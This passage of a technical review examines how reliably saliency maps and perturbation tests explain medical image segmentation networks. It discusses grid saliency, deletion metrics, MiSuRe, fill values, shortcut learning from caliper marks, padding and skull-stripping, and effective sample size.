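Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, built a method on this principle. They leave the object's own pixels untouched, replace everything around it with a constant colour, and look for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the network's original output. Let $T$ be the object's pixels, $f_j$ the output at pixel $j$, and $x_M$ the image after a mask $M$ has restored some of the surroundings. They minimise

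$$\lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\big(f_j(x) - f_j(x_M),\, 0\big)$$

The first term keeps the restored area small, and the second penalises any loss of output on the object.

One test of the method used U-Nets trained to rely on a known part of the context. The training images showed handwritten digits with one background texture in the upper half and another in the lower half, and one digit always appeared with a particular texture. The U-Nets segmented this digit less well on images without the pairing, so they had learned to rely on the texture. More than 90% of the new method's saliency outside the digit fell in the half with the paired texture. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients put about 50% there, the share expected by chance.

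This is good evidence because Hoyer and colleagues built the right answer into the images, so they knew it without running another deletion test. The result is also consistent with the failure of gradient maps to predict what happened when Spagnolo and colleagues moved lesions onto a black background. But digits on textures are very different from medical scans, and a texture that fills half the image is easy to find for a method that searches a coarse grid of 4 × 4 cells.

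The same approach can explain a mistake. In one photograph, a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly.

A simpler option is to run separate deletion tests inside and outside the structure, as Sakib, Aranya and colleagues do in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*. They track $s$, the average probability of the object's class over the expert's mask. One run replaces the highest-ranked 20% of the pixels inside the mask with a mean value, and the other does the same to the highest-ranked 20% outside it. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the two deletion drops are

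$$D_{\text{in}} = \frac{s(x) - s(x^{(\text{in})})}{s(x)}, \qquad D_{\text{out}} = \frac{s(x) - s(x^{(\text{out})})}{s(x)}$$

If $s$ falls from 0.80 to 0.40 after the deletion inside, and from 0.80 to 0.72 after the deletion outside, the relative drops are 0.5 and 0.1. Sakib and colleagues call the ratio $|D_{\text{out}}|/|D_{\text{in}}|$ leakage and treat a high value as a fault in the map. In this example, leakage is 0.2.

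For medical images, that seems to me the wrong way round.

A high $D_{\text{out}}$ means the map found surroundings that the network uses, as a faithful map should. In the earlier example of the nodule and the caliper mark, removing the mark lowered the score by 80% and smoothing the nodule lowered it by 5%. A map that correctly highlighted the mark would have a leakage of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 and would rank far below a map that did not highlight it on the benchmark.

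Sakib and colleagues used three networks (DeepLabV3, FCN and the lighter LRASPP) on two collections of everyday photographs, not medical scans. They compared Seg-Grad-CAM, its elementwise version, a map made by hiding each square of a 14 × 14 grid in turn, and their own combination of the previous two.

The results show a trade-off between faithfulness and stability. Deleting the elementwise map's top pixels inside the object lowered $s$ by 22% on one collection and 29% on the other, and deleting the hidden-square map's top pixels lowered it about twice as much. But the hidden-square map was less stable. When the researchers slightly changed a photograph's noise, brightness, contrast or sharpness, or flipped it, the elementwise maps before and after had an average correlation of 0.98, compared with about 0.83 for the hidden-square maps. The combination fell between the two. It beat the elementwise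 map on deletion in all 17 runs, but Sakib and colleagues did not test for statistical significance.

Stability alone is weak evidence for a map, since an edge detector's output would also be stable. The hidden-square map has an advantage on the deletion test because it is made by hiding pixels and measuring the fall in the same score that the test uses. On the insertion test, it came last of the four methods on both collections.

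A few images can dominate these averages. For DeepLabV3 on one collection, the elementwise map's average $|D_{\text{out}}|$ was about 2.6. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so an average above 1 means that in some images, deleting the surroundings raised the network's confidence in the object by more than 100%. This can happen only when the original probability was low.

### The smallest region that is enough

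An insertion test can also be used to make a map. In *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) look for a minimally sufficient region, a small part of the image from which the network can reproduce its mask. They first set every pixel outside the predicted mask to zero and run the network again. If the new mask has a Dice score of 0.9 or less with the original, they widen the region by about 3 pixels and repeat the test. Once the score passes 0.9, an optimiser prunes the region, balancing its size and smoothness against the loss of Dice.

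MiSuRe was compared with Seg-Grad-CAM and RISE on abdominal CT slices and photographs. In the table, the Dice score measures the overlap between the mask from the kept pixels and the original mask. The last column is the number of kept pixels divided by the number of pixels in the structure.

| Images and network | Method | Dice score | Pixels kept per pixel of the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT, U-Net | Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 254 |
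| CT, U-Net | RISE | 0.94 | 319 |
| CT, U-Net | MiSuRe | 0.80 | 11.4 |
| CT, TransUNet | Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 89 |
| CT, TransUNet | RISE | 0.92 | 300 |
| CT, TransUNet | MiSuRe | 0.78 | 12.6 |
| Photographs, DeepLabV3 | Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Photographs, DeepLabV3 | RISE | 0.88 | 9.2 |
| Photographs, DeepLabV3 | MiSuRe | 0.81 | 0.22 |

On CT, Seg-Grad-CAM kept far more of the image than MiSuRe but reproduced the mask less accurately, so much of what it highlighted was of little use to the network. RISE had the highest Dice scores but often kept a large part of the slice.

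On CT, MiSuRe kept over 11 times as many pixels as the organ contained, but on photographs it kept only about a fifth of the object's pixels, mostly along the edges. Hasany and colleagues suggest that the network needs more context to separate organs from the tissue around them because the two look alike, but they say this needs further study. Small structures also raise the CT average, because the ratio of kept pixels to organ pixels tends to increase as a structure gets smaller. A window shaped like the predicted mask may also reveal the outline the network is supposed to find, since the network could partly be tracing the edge between the kept pixels and those set to zero.

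Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, criticize MiSuRe for assuming that only the pixels around a structure determine its mask. This assumption fails for networks that combine information from distant parts of an image, such as transformers. The window can grow to reach a distant pixel, but it stops growing once it contains enough of the image for the network to reproduce the mask. If a network can find a nodule from either its texture or a distant caliper mark, MiSuRe will probably stop at the nodule and never test the mark. Its map shows one set of pixels that is enough to reproduce the mask, but pixels outside that set may also influence the network.

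### What to put in the hole

All these tests replace pixels with something else, and no replacement is neutral in a scan.

Brioso and colleagues remove regions of a CT scan by setting them to −1,024 Hounsfield units, the value of air, so deleting part of the liver leaves what looks like a pocket of gas. The network may then react to the gas rather than to the missing liver. The researchers acknowledge that such images may differ too much from real scans, and plan to try filling the gap with realistic tissue.

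Setting part of a scan to zero often turns it grey rather than black. Many researchers subtract the mean intensity from a scan and divide by the standard deviation before giving it to the network, so zero becomes the scan's average brightness. If the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 50, a lesion with an intensity of 110 becomes 0.2, and setting it to zero barely changes it. The black background changes much more, from −2 to 0. A deletion test with zeros could therefore make the background look more important than the lesion.

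Blurring is meant to keep the altered image realistic. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time with a heavily blurred copy, on photographs with plenty of fine detail. Jiang and colleagues point out that many parts of a medical image have little texture, so blurring hardly changes them. Blurring or blackening a dark background does nothing, even though some networks may use the background to locate structures. Adding weak noise also has little effect, and strong noise ruins the image. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) tries to avoid both problems in medical classifiers by computing the noise separately for each image.

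Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the replacement matters, using a transformer that classifies breast MRI as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They deleted patches from the 116 test scans in four ways. Their "black" and "white" were 10 standard deviations below and above the mean, more extreme than anything in the test scans. A third replacement was the lowest intensity in each scan. Attention masking replaces nothing, because it leaves the patch out of the transformer's attention calculation. Lower scores are better:

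| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM did barely better than random order (0.347 against 0.355), and their confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did much better than random order (0.336 against 0.512). The maps and the network were the same in both tests. Black patches probably disrupted the network so badly that their position hardly mattered. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random order with black patches, but clearly better with attention masking.

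Filling patches with the lowest intensity in each scan separated Grad-CAM from random order almost as well as attention masking did. That intensity is also dark, so darkness itself was not the problem, but it had already appeared in the network's inputs. The choice of fill value matters for segmentation because a U-Net requires a number at every pixel, so a patch can't be left out.

In Poolpol and colleagues' results, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the top two methods with all four replacements, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The replacement had a much greater effect on how far the good maps stood out from random order than on the ranking, although Poolpol and colleagues say the ranking depends strongly on it.

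They also tested whether some methods score better because they start with more information. Plain attention rollout ignores the class, so to compare Grad-CAM with it more fairly, they averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for random order. Gradient attention rollout worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as plain attention rollout at 0.413. HiResCAM hardly changed, going from 0.417 to 0.421.

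Much of the advantage of the two best methods therefore seems to come from targeting a specific class, although averaging may also damage a map in other ways. A segmentation study has the same problem if it compares a Grad-CAM map for one lesion with an attention map for the whole scan, because only the Grad-CAM map targets that lesion. Poolpol and colleagues tested a single network, which classified just 57% of the test scans correctly, so their ranking may not hold for other networks.

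### Patches from other patients

Jiang and colleagues fill the hole with real image content from other patients. They select a region of 32 × 32 pixels whose segmentation they want to explain and divide the rest of the image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels. They replace one patch with a block cropped at random from another image, run the network, and record how the Dice score inside the region changes. After doing this with $N = 50$ different blocks, they average the changes:

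$$E_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[D\big(x^{(i,t)}\big) - D(x)\right]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the Dice score in the region for the original image, and $x^{(i,t)}$ is the image with block $t$ in place of patch $i$. The map shows a patch in red if $E_i$ is negative, meaning the original patch helped the segmentation, and in blue if $E_i$ is positive, meaning the patch harmed it. A 256 × 256 pixel image has about 1,000 such patches, so explaining one region could take about 50,000 runs of the network. To save time, they try three blocks first and ignore the patch if none changes the Dice score by at least 0.02.

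The replacement is realistic within the patch, but its edges may not match the surrounding image, and the seam could affect the network's output. A patch outside the region can also still be inside the structure. Skin lesions are often larger than the region, so a patch that helps may just contain more of the same lesion.

The Dice score here presumably compares the network's mask with an expert's, because a comparison with the network's own original mask would start at 1 and could never improve. The map therefore shows what makes the segmentation right or wrong. This is useful for finding faults, but the map can't be computed for a new patient without an expert's mask.

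They applied the method to 12 networks, from the original U-Net to designs from 2025. Averaged over the networks, the patches divided as follows:

| | Skin lesions | Retinal vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that help | 25% | 21% |
| Patches that harm | 26% | 19% |
| Patches that don't matter | 49% | 61% |

The share of patches that didn't matter varied widely between networks. For the U-Net, it was 71% on skin lesions and 84% on vessels, while for UNeXt it was 32% and 34%. Convolutional networks mostly used nearby pixels, and networks that process an image in windows or row by row produced maps with matching blocks or stripes. These patterns are evidence for the method, since it uses no information about the networks' design.

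Jiang and colleagues take the large share of harmful patches as a sign that misleading context is common, though they note that a patch that harms one region may help another. But even if a patch has no consistent effect, its average effect over 50 random blocks will still be slightly above or below zero. About half of such patches would seem helpful and half harmful, so the near-even split on skin lesions could partly be noise.

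To compare methods, they perturbed the ten areas that each map ranked highest and scored the effect. Higher is better, and the scores are averages over the 12 networks:

| | Skin lesions (50 test images) | Retinal vessels (28 test images) |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.086 | 0.046 |
| MiSuRe | 0.153 | 0.369 |
| Patch replacement | 0.373 | 0.616 |

Patch replacement had the highest score for every network on both kinds of image. But it ranks patches by the effect of replacing them, so it is likely to do well on a score that perturbs the top-ranked patches. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* reports a similar result for classifiers. Occlusion, which hides parts of an image and measures the effect, initially produced steeper deletion and insertion curves than the paper's own method. A fairer comparison would use one kind of replacement to make the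 maps and another to score them.

Seg-Grad-CAM's low scores are harder to dismiss, because a faithful map should highlight influential patches however it was made. Low resolution may partly explain the scores. In a U-Net that halves the resolution four times, one bottleneck cell covers four of these patches, so the map can't rank them properly, especially around thin vessels. Scores for random patches would show whether Seg-Grad-CAM did better than chance. A stricter comparison would be to rank patches by their distance from the region. This ranking needs no explanation method and might do well on networks that mostly use nearby pixels.

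## Shortcuts, artifacts and preprocessing

A deletion test can show that a network relies on a caliper mark, but only if someone thinks to delete it. Engineers hope saliency maps will help them find cues that nobody suspected the network was using.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the anatomy or disease of interest. In segmentation every pixel has a label, so a shortcut can indicate either that a structure is somewhere in the image, as the word "femur" in a corner would, or which pixels belong to it, as a cross at each end of the bone would. Legitimate context, such as the tissue around a multiple sclerosis lesion, differs from a shortcut because it will also be there in the next patient's scan, whereas the word and the crosses may not be.

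Test scores often don't reveal a shortcut. If the test images come from the same collection as the training images, they contain the same marks, and the Dice score stays high.

A classifier can answer "femur" from text in the image alone, but a segmentation network has to draw the bone, and the text doesn't contain its outline. A network that relies on text therefore probably won't draw a convincing femur where there is none. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this protects only against false positives, and that the network may still fail to draw a real femur when the text is missing.

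### Caliper marks in fetal ultrasound

To measure a fetus, a sonographer freezes the image, places calipers at the ends of the structure being measured and adds text. Hospitals store these marked images, and networks learn from them. But a network that outlines organs during a live scan has to work on images without these marks.

Lin and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 80% of a set of 3,775 third-trimester ultrasound images, which showed 13 structures in four views. They ran it on the test images twice, once with the marks and once after inpainting, in which software fills the marked pixels to resemble their surroundings. The Dice score was lower after inpainting in all four views.

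Inpainting can damage an image, so the repair may explain part of this loss. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment, using 110 screen recordings in which the sonographer froze the image and then added the marks. The underlying ultrasound picture stayed the same, so a reliable network should draw the same mask before and after. They measured the agreement between the two masks, again with the Dice score, for the original network and for one they had trained on inpainted images.

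| View | Dice with marks | Dice after inpainting | Agreement in videos, original network | Agreement in videos, network trained on inpainted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.770 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 0.984 |
| Abdomen | 0.821 | 0.789 | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| Femur | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.954 |
| Cervix | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.824 | 0.970 |

Some severe failures don't show in the averages. For the femur, the original network's agreement had a mean Dice score of 0.915 and a standard deviation of 0.196. Since a Dice score can't exceed 1, the mask must have changed drastically in some of the videos. Training on inpainted images made the masks much more stable, though stable masks can still be inaccurate.

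A saliency map worked in this case. In a reply to a reviewer, Lin and colleagues report that a Grad-CAM map in their supplement shows the network using the calipers and text. However, they already suspected that the network was using these marks, and made the map from an image that contained them.

### Lesions in the middle of the picture

The other shortcut in the same paper relies on the lesion's position rather than on a mark. People who photograph skin lesions center them, so in the ISIC 2017 collection the pixels near the border nearly always show healthy skin. A network can exploit this only if it can detect where the border is, and zero padding makes this possible.

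A 3 × 3 filter needs neighbours on every side, which pixels at the border don't have. Most networks therefore surround the image with zeros to keep the output the same size as the input. A filter that adds three adjacent pixels gives 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 in the middle of a row of fives, but 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 at the end of the row. Later layers carry this difference inward. In a U-Net that has two 3 × 3 filters at each level and halves the resolution four times, the padding can affect output pixels up to roughly 90 pixels from the border. This region covers most of a 256 × 256 image, although the effect is presumably strongest near the edge.

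Lin and colleagues trained one U-Net on the original photographs and another on one randomly chosen quarter of each, so that many lesions touched the border. The U-Net trained on whole photographs had trouble with lesions near the border, and its Dice score declined with distance from the centre. The one trained on quarters did about equally well everywhere.

Cutting an image into quarters often slices through the lesion, and enlarging a quarter to the size of a full image doubles the lesion's apparent size. The first U-Net's training data contained few large, incomplete lesions, which may explain some of its errors. Lin and colleagues suggest replacing the zero padding with mirrored or repeated edge pixels, but report no results. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the network relied on position, but weaker evidence that padding was the reason.

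Random cropping during training is an easy remedy, but Lin and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 used it. One reviewer thought the problem self-evident and already solved. Lin and colleagues disagreed, replying that random cropping may cut away the lesion and may lower a network's score on validation images with centred lesions. A more robust network can therefore look worse on a benchmark. They also point to published networks that miss lesions near the image border, and expect trouble with photographs that patients take on their phones. Transformers may have the same problem, since many use no padding but receive an explicit code for the position of each patch.

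### When the map shows no heat on an artifact

Someone who has looked through a few dozen saliency maps and seen heat only on organs may conclude: "The map puts no weight on an artifact, so the network does not rely on one." This argument needs three premises:

1. The map is faithful.
2. The artifact is present in the images examined.
3. The artifact has a location.

If caliper marks have been erased from the test images, a saliency map can't show whether the network relies on them, even if the map is perfectly faithful. Suppose an engineer trains a network on ultrasound images with these marks, erases them from the test images and then computes the maps. The maps can't highlight the missing marks, but the network still relies on them, and its masks get worse without them. If the network misses the organ altogether, the engineer would need an expert's mask to choose the pixels whose scores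 the map explains, and the map would at best show what little evidence remained.

Rare artifacts cause the same problem even without any cleaning. If an artifact occurs in 2% of scans, an engineer who inspects 20 randomly chosen maps has a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% chance of seeing no scan that contains it.

Some shortcuts have no specific location on a saliency map. The padded zeros lie outside the scan, so the map has no pixels for them. A lesion's distance from the border is not a property of any one pixel. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image.

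A simple calculation shows how such a cue disappears from a gradient map. Suppose a tumour score is the sum of two averages, the brightness of the whole 256 × 256 image and the brightness of a 100-pixel text tag:

$$S = \frac{1}{65{,}536}\sum_{i} x_i + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i \in \text{tag}} x_i$$

Brightening the whole image by 1 raises each average by 1, so the two cues matter equally. But the derivative is about 0.01 at each pixel in the tag and 0.000015 at each pixel elsewhere, more than 650 times smaller. After rescaling, the tag is bright red and the rest of the map is black. The value at each pixel is correct, but a reader would conclude that the network used only the tag.

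If a shortcut cue, such as scanner noise, is also present within the tumour, a saliency map may highlight the tumour because of that cue, and the map would look ideal.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

To find out how often maps reveal a shortcut, researchers plant one in the training data and check whether the map points to it.

In the most direct test on segmentation networks, which used digits and background textures, gradient maps located the planted texture no better than chance. Hoyer and colleagues also measured whether total saliency outside a digit was higher for the digit with the planted texture than for the others, which could at least warn of a problem. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad didn't show this difference reliably. Integrated gradients did about as well as the method that searches for the smallest sufficient surroundings, but it also gave high values to digits without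 a planted texture. An engineer would have needed to choose a threshold for the warning, and would still not have known which half of the background was responsible.

Most of the medical evidence comes from classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and to assess knee X-rays. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to all images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the artifact if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

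They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. These are the results for images that contained the tag:

| | Hand, network uses tag | Hand, network ignores tag | Knee, network uses tag | Knee, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
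| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network ignored it. On the knee X-rays, SmoothGrad barely distinguished the two cases. A text tag has sharp, bright edges, which may produce heat even if the network doesn't use the tag. Heat on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

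None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Blur has a location, but it changes how pixels look together without adding an object a viewer could recognise.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the case of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only clean images. They compared the maps of a network that relied on the tag with those of a normal network. For bone age, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps fail to reveal an unknown shortcut. But by their own scale, anything from 0.2 to 0.4 is only weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps. Still, nothing in the differences points to a tag, and two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the compatible conclusion that explanations often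 contain a good deal of information about a network's reliance on artifacts, but in a form that people often can't see.

In a user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. For a classifier with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about shortcuts. The maps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier.

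Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a wider range of methods. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and added an artifact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training images that showed the disease. The artifact was a hospital tag, a set of bright vertical lines or a dark area covering the lower part of the image. The more often it appeared in training, the better the classifiers scored on test images with the same artifact, and at 100% their score was almost perfect.

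For each map, they measured what share of the artifact's pixels were in the hottest 10% of the map, using only images in which the artifact had changed the prediction. A random map would score about 0.1. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the artifact, because a method that traces edges will highlight a tag in any network. This result agrees with the high false alarm scores in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, where the same method also highlighted the tag most strongly.

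SHAP, a relative of the KernelSHAP method that Brioso and colleagues used on CT, did best among the methods that work on an existing network. It found tags very well but did poorly on the bright lines, which are too long and thin to fit the regions it hides. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP over gradient-based methods, but it is slow for 3D segmentation, where KernelSHAP took at least an hour per case.

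Attri-Net, a classifier that draws a map for each disease and then makes its prediction from the map, gave the most balanced results. It was the only method that showed the bright lines in a form people could interpret. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a later test in which the planted text "CXR-ROOM1" was legible in the network's overall explanation for an enlarged heart. Faint text also appeared in the explanation for oedema, although the researchers had planted the tag only for enlarged heart. They suggest this happened because the two conditions often occur together. These results can't simply carry over to an ordinary U-Net, because Attri-Net uses its maps to make predictions.

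An engineer can also look for shortcuts without a saliency map. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) try to find the layers of a medical network where a shortcut appears. They use prediction depth, which measures how difficult an image is for the network, and a measure of the difference between two distributions. They report that this isolates the layers for several shortcuts, networks and datasets, and that a shortcut's visual complexity correlates with how deep it appears and how much the network relies on it. The method doesn't require the shortcut to be in a particular place in the image, but an engineer can't learn from the layer alone what to remove from the scan.

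### How preprocessing removes, hides and creates shortcuts

Cleaning the training images can remove a shortcut. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, measured the benefit for a classifier that had to recognise standard views of the head, abdomen and femur. They trained it on 2,830 marked images, either as they were or after cleaning by one of six methods. The table compares three of these methods with no cleaning:

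| Cleaning method | Test images with marks | Test images without marks | Images from another country, without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes over the marks | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Interpolation from nearby pixels | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| U-Net trained to erase marks | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.4% |

Without cleaning, accuracy was 11 points lower on the unmarked images. Image quality explains some of this gap, because sonographers put marks on their best images. But it can't explain why every cleaning method narrowed the gap considerably.

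Cleaning didn't help on the images from the other country, but adding unmarked images to the training set did. When 23% of the training images had no marks, accuracy on the foreign images was 84.7% without cleaning, and cleaning lowered it to between 80.9% and 83.1%. Only two of these six declines were statistically significant on their own, so cleaning may not have done harm. On the domestic images without marks, however, cleaning worked much better than the added images alone.

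If a hospital cleans marks only from the images it feeds to a trained network, the shortcut stays in the network's weights, which were learned from uncleaned images. The saliency maps look better without the marks, but the network has lost evidence it depends on. A reviewer who compared the maps before and after cleaning could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

Cleaning can also create a shortcut. A black box over a caliper still marks its position, and the layout of the boxes may reveal which part of the body the sonographer measured. Mikolaj and colleagues acknowledge that several of their methods leave visible traces that carry such information. Black boxes gave the lowest accuracy of all six methods on the unmarked domestic images, as one would expect if the classifier had learned partly from the boxes. An integrated gradients map with a black baseline couldn't reveal this,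 because it assigns zero attribution to black pixels.

Skull-stripping, a common step in brain MRI, deletes everything outside the brain and leaves a sharp edge against a black background. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) studied its effect on classifiers, using 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it. The researchers trained the same type of network on scans with and without the skull. They also trained it on versions with no grey texture, in which every voxel above a cut-off became white and every other voxel black.

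| | Skull left in | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey values | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, highest cut-off | 78.0% | 81.6% |

After the skull was removed, the grey values had little effect on accuracy, which was 78% to 80% even with the two lower cut-offs. The heat maps are consistent with this, since most of the heat for the stripped scans lay along the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules to divide it among the inputs.

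They call this a shortcut, which is debatable because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline carries real information about the disease. They also describe brain volume as a well-established marker. The outline would be an artifact if the stripping software cut shrunken brains differently from healthy ones and the network learned from the cut. Running the trained network on the same scans stripped with a different program would help to show whether this happened. The benefit of stripping is also uncertain, because they tuned the network's design on stripped scans.

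A segmentation model could use a sharp artificial edge as a landmark for position, much as it can use zero padding. Nobody has shown this for skull-stripping, but cropping a scan to a box around the organ clearly risks repeating the problem with the skin lesions.

### The map belongs to the processed scan

A saliency map explains the output for the image the network received, which can differ greatly from the scan on the clinician's screen. Tinauer and colleagues compared the heat maps of networks trained on skull-stripped and unstripped versions of the same scans, starting from the same random weights. In each map, they kept the hottest voxels that together held 40% of the heat. The IoU between these regions was only 0.06. Both maps could be right, since each explains a different network with a different input. But anyone who lays the map for the stripped scan over the original may wrongly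 conclude that the network received the skull as input and didn't use it.

Intensity scaling causes a less obvious mismatch. Software often clips a CT scan to a range of, say, −100 to 240 Hounsfield units. A calcification at 800 units then reaches the network as 240. If $x_i$ is the original value of a voxel and $x'_i = \mathrm{clip}(x_i)$ the processed one, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x'_i}\cdot\mathrm{clip}'(x_i)$$

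The last factor is 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. For the same network and patient, the calcification can therefore be bright on a map of the processed scan and black on a map of the original. The map of the processed scan is usually more informative, because the calcification may matter a great deal even though making it slightly brighter would change nothing. But a clinician who sees the calcification highlighted on that map should know that the network can't distinguish 800 units from 300.

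Resampling and cropping move the voxels, so software must reverse these steps before displaying the saliency map over the original scan. If the offset is wrong by a few millimetres, the highlight for a small lesion appears over healthy tissue.

### What a location leaves out

In *Improving deep learning explainability by elucidating texture-based learning patterns*, Abdullah, Billah and colleagues (2026) used texture filters to find out which patterns a network relies on within the pixels that a map highlights. They trained six types of segmentation network on mammograms, photographs of skin lesions and images of polyps. Each network was trained on either the original images or versions passed through one of nine filters.

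The filter that worked best smooths the image in one direction and measures changes in brightness in the other. It gives zero on a uniform patch, however bright the patch is. These are the IoU scores for two of the networks:

| | DeepLabV3, original | DeepLabV3, filtered | U-Net, original | U-Net, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Polyps | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
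| Mammograms | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Abdullah and colleagues conclude that networks rely on texture. For skin lesions, the filtered images worked nearly as well as the originals, but the U-Net lost a good deal of accuracy on polyps. The filter also responds to the outline of a lesion, so a network trained on filtered images could be using shape as much as texture.

Most importantly, these networks learned from images in which the filter had removed most other evidence. Their scores show how well a network can segment using what remains, but a network trained on the original images may have learned to use something else. To check for this, Abdullah and colleagues compared the internal feature maps of networks trained on filtered and original images. For HRNet on mammograms, the similarity was 0.67 both with the filter that gave the best segmentation and with a quite different filter,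 so the comparison can't show which pattern the original network used.

Testing the original network directly would be more informative. An engineer could keep its weights fixed, smooth the texture inside a lesion while preserving its outline and average brightness, and check whether the mask changes. The engineer could also test cues without a location by shifting the lesion towards the border, or rescaling the intensities to match another scanner, and running the network again.

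## Small training sets and unstable maps

Editing the scan and running the network again tests only one trained network. Retraining from different random starting weights, or on different patients, may produce a network that draws nearly the same masks but gives a different saliency map. The maps probably vary more when the training set is small, and segmentation sets are often smaller than they look.

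### Patients and voxels

Ten scans of 256 × 256 × 100 voxels give a segmentation network more than 65 million labels to learn from. But neighbouring voxels look alike and usually have the same label, and all the voxels of one patient share that patient's anatomy and scanner.

Cutting scans into patches hides how few patients there are. With 100 patches from each of 10 patients, a paper can truthfully report 1,000 training examples. Statisticians estimate how many independent examples such a set is worth from a correlation $\rho$. It is 1 if a feature is the same in all of a patient's patches, and 0 if those patches are no more alike than patches from different patients. For $n$ patients with $m$ patches each,

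$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 1,000 patches are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. Cutting ten times as many patches from the same patients raises this only to 99, while recruiting ten times as many patients raises it to 917. For a feature such as the type of scanner, $\rho$ is 1 and the set is equivalent to 10 examples, however many patches each patient provides. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to what a network can learn.

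Test sets have the same problem. *FTU-Seek* (2026) trained networks to outline small structures in tissue slides, and repeated the training with five random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a computer's random choices). For one structure, the Dice score with 1,000 randomly chosen background patches was 83.92% ± 0.54%. The ± 0.54% measures the effect of random choices in training. The internal test set had only two slides, and a third could have changed the score by much more. The paper advises caution for this reason.

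### Patterns that fit by chance

Suppose a network could use any of 1,000 irrelevant yes/no features, and each has a probability of one half of matching a patient's yes/no label, such as whether there is a tumour. The expected number of features that match every patient is

$$1{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 1 \quad \text{for 10 patients}, \qquad 1{,}000 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.001 \quad \text{for 20.}$$

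With 10 patients, an average of about one useless feature will look like a perfect predictor, assuming that matches in different patients are independent. If the 20 "patients" are 10 people scanned twice, and the features are the same in both scans, the expected number is still about one. If the features are also independent of each other, the probability that at least one matches all 10 patients is 62%.

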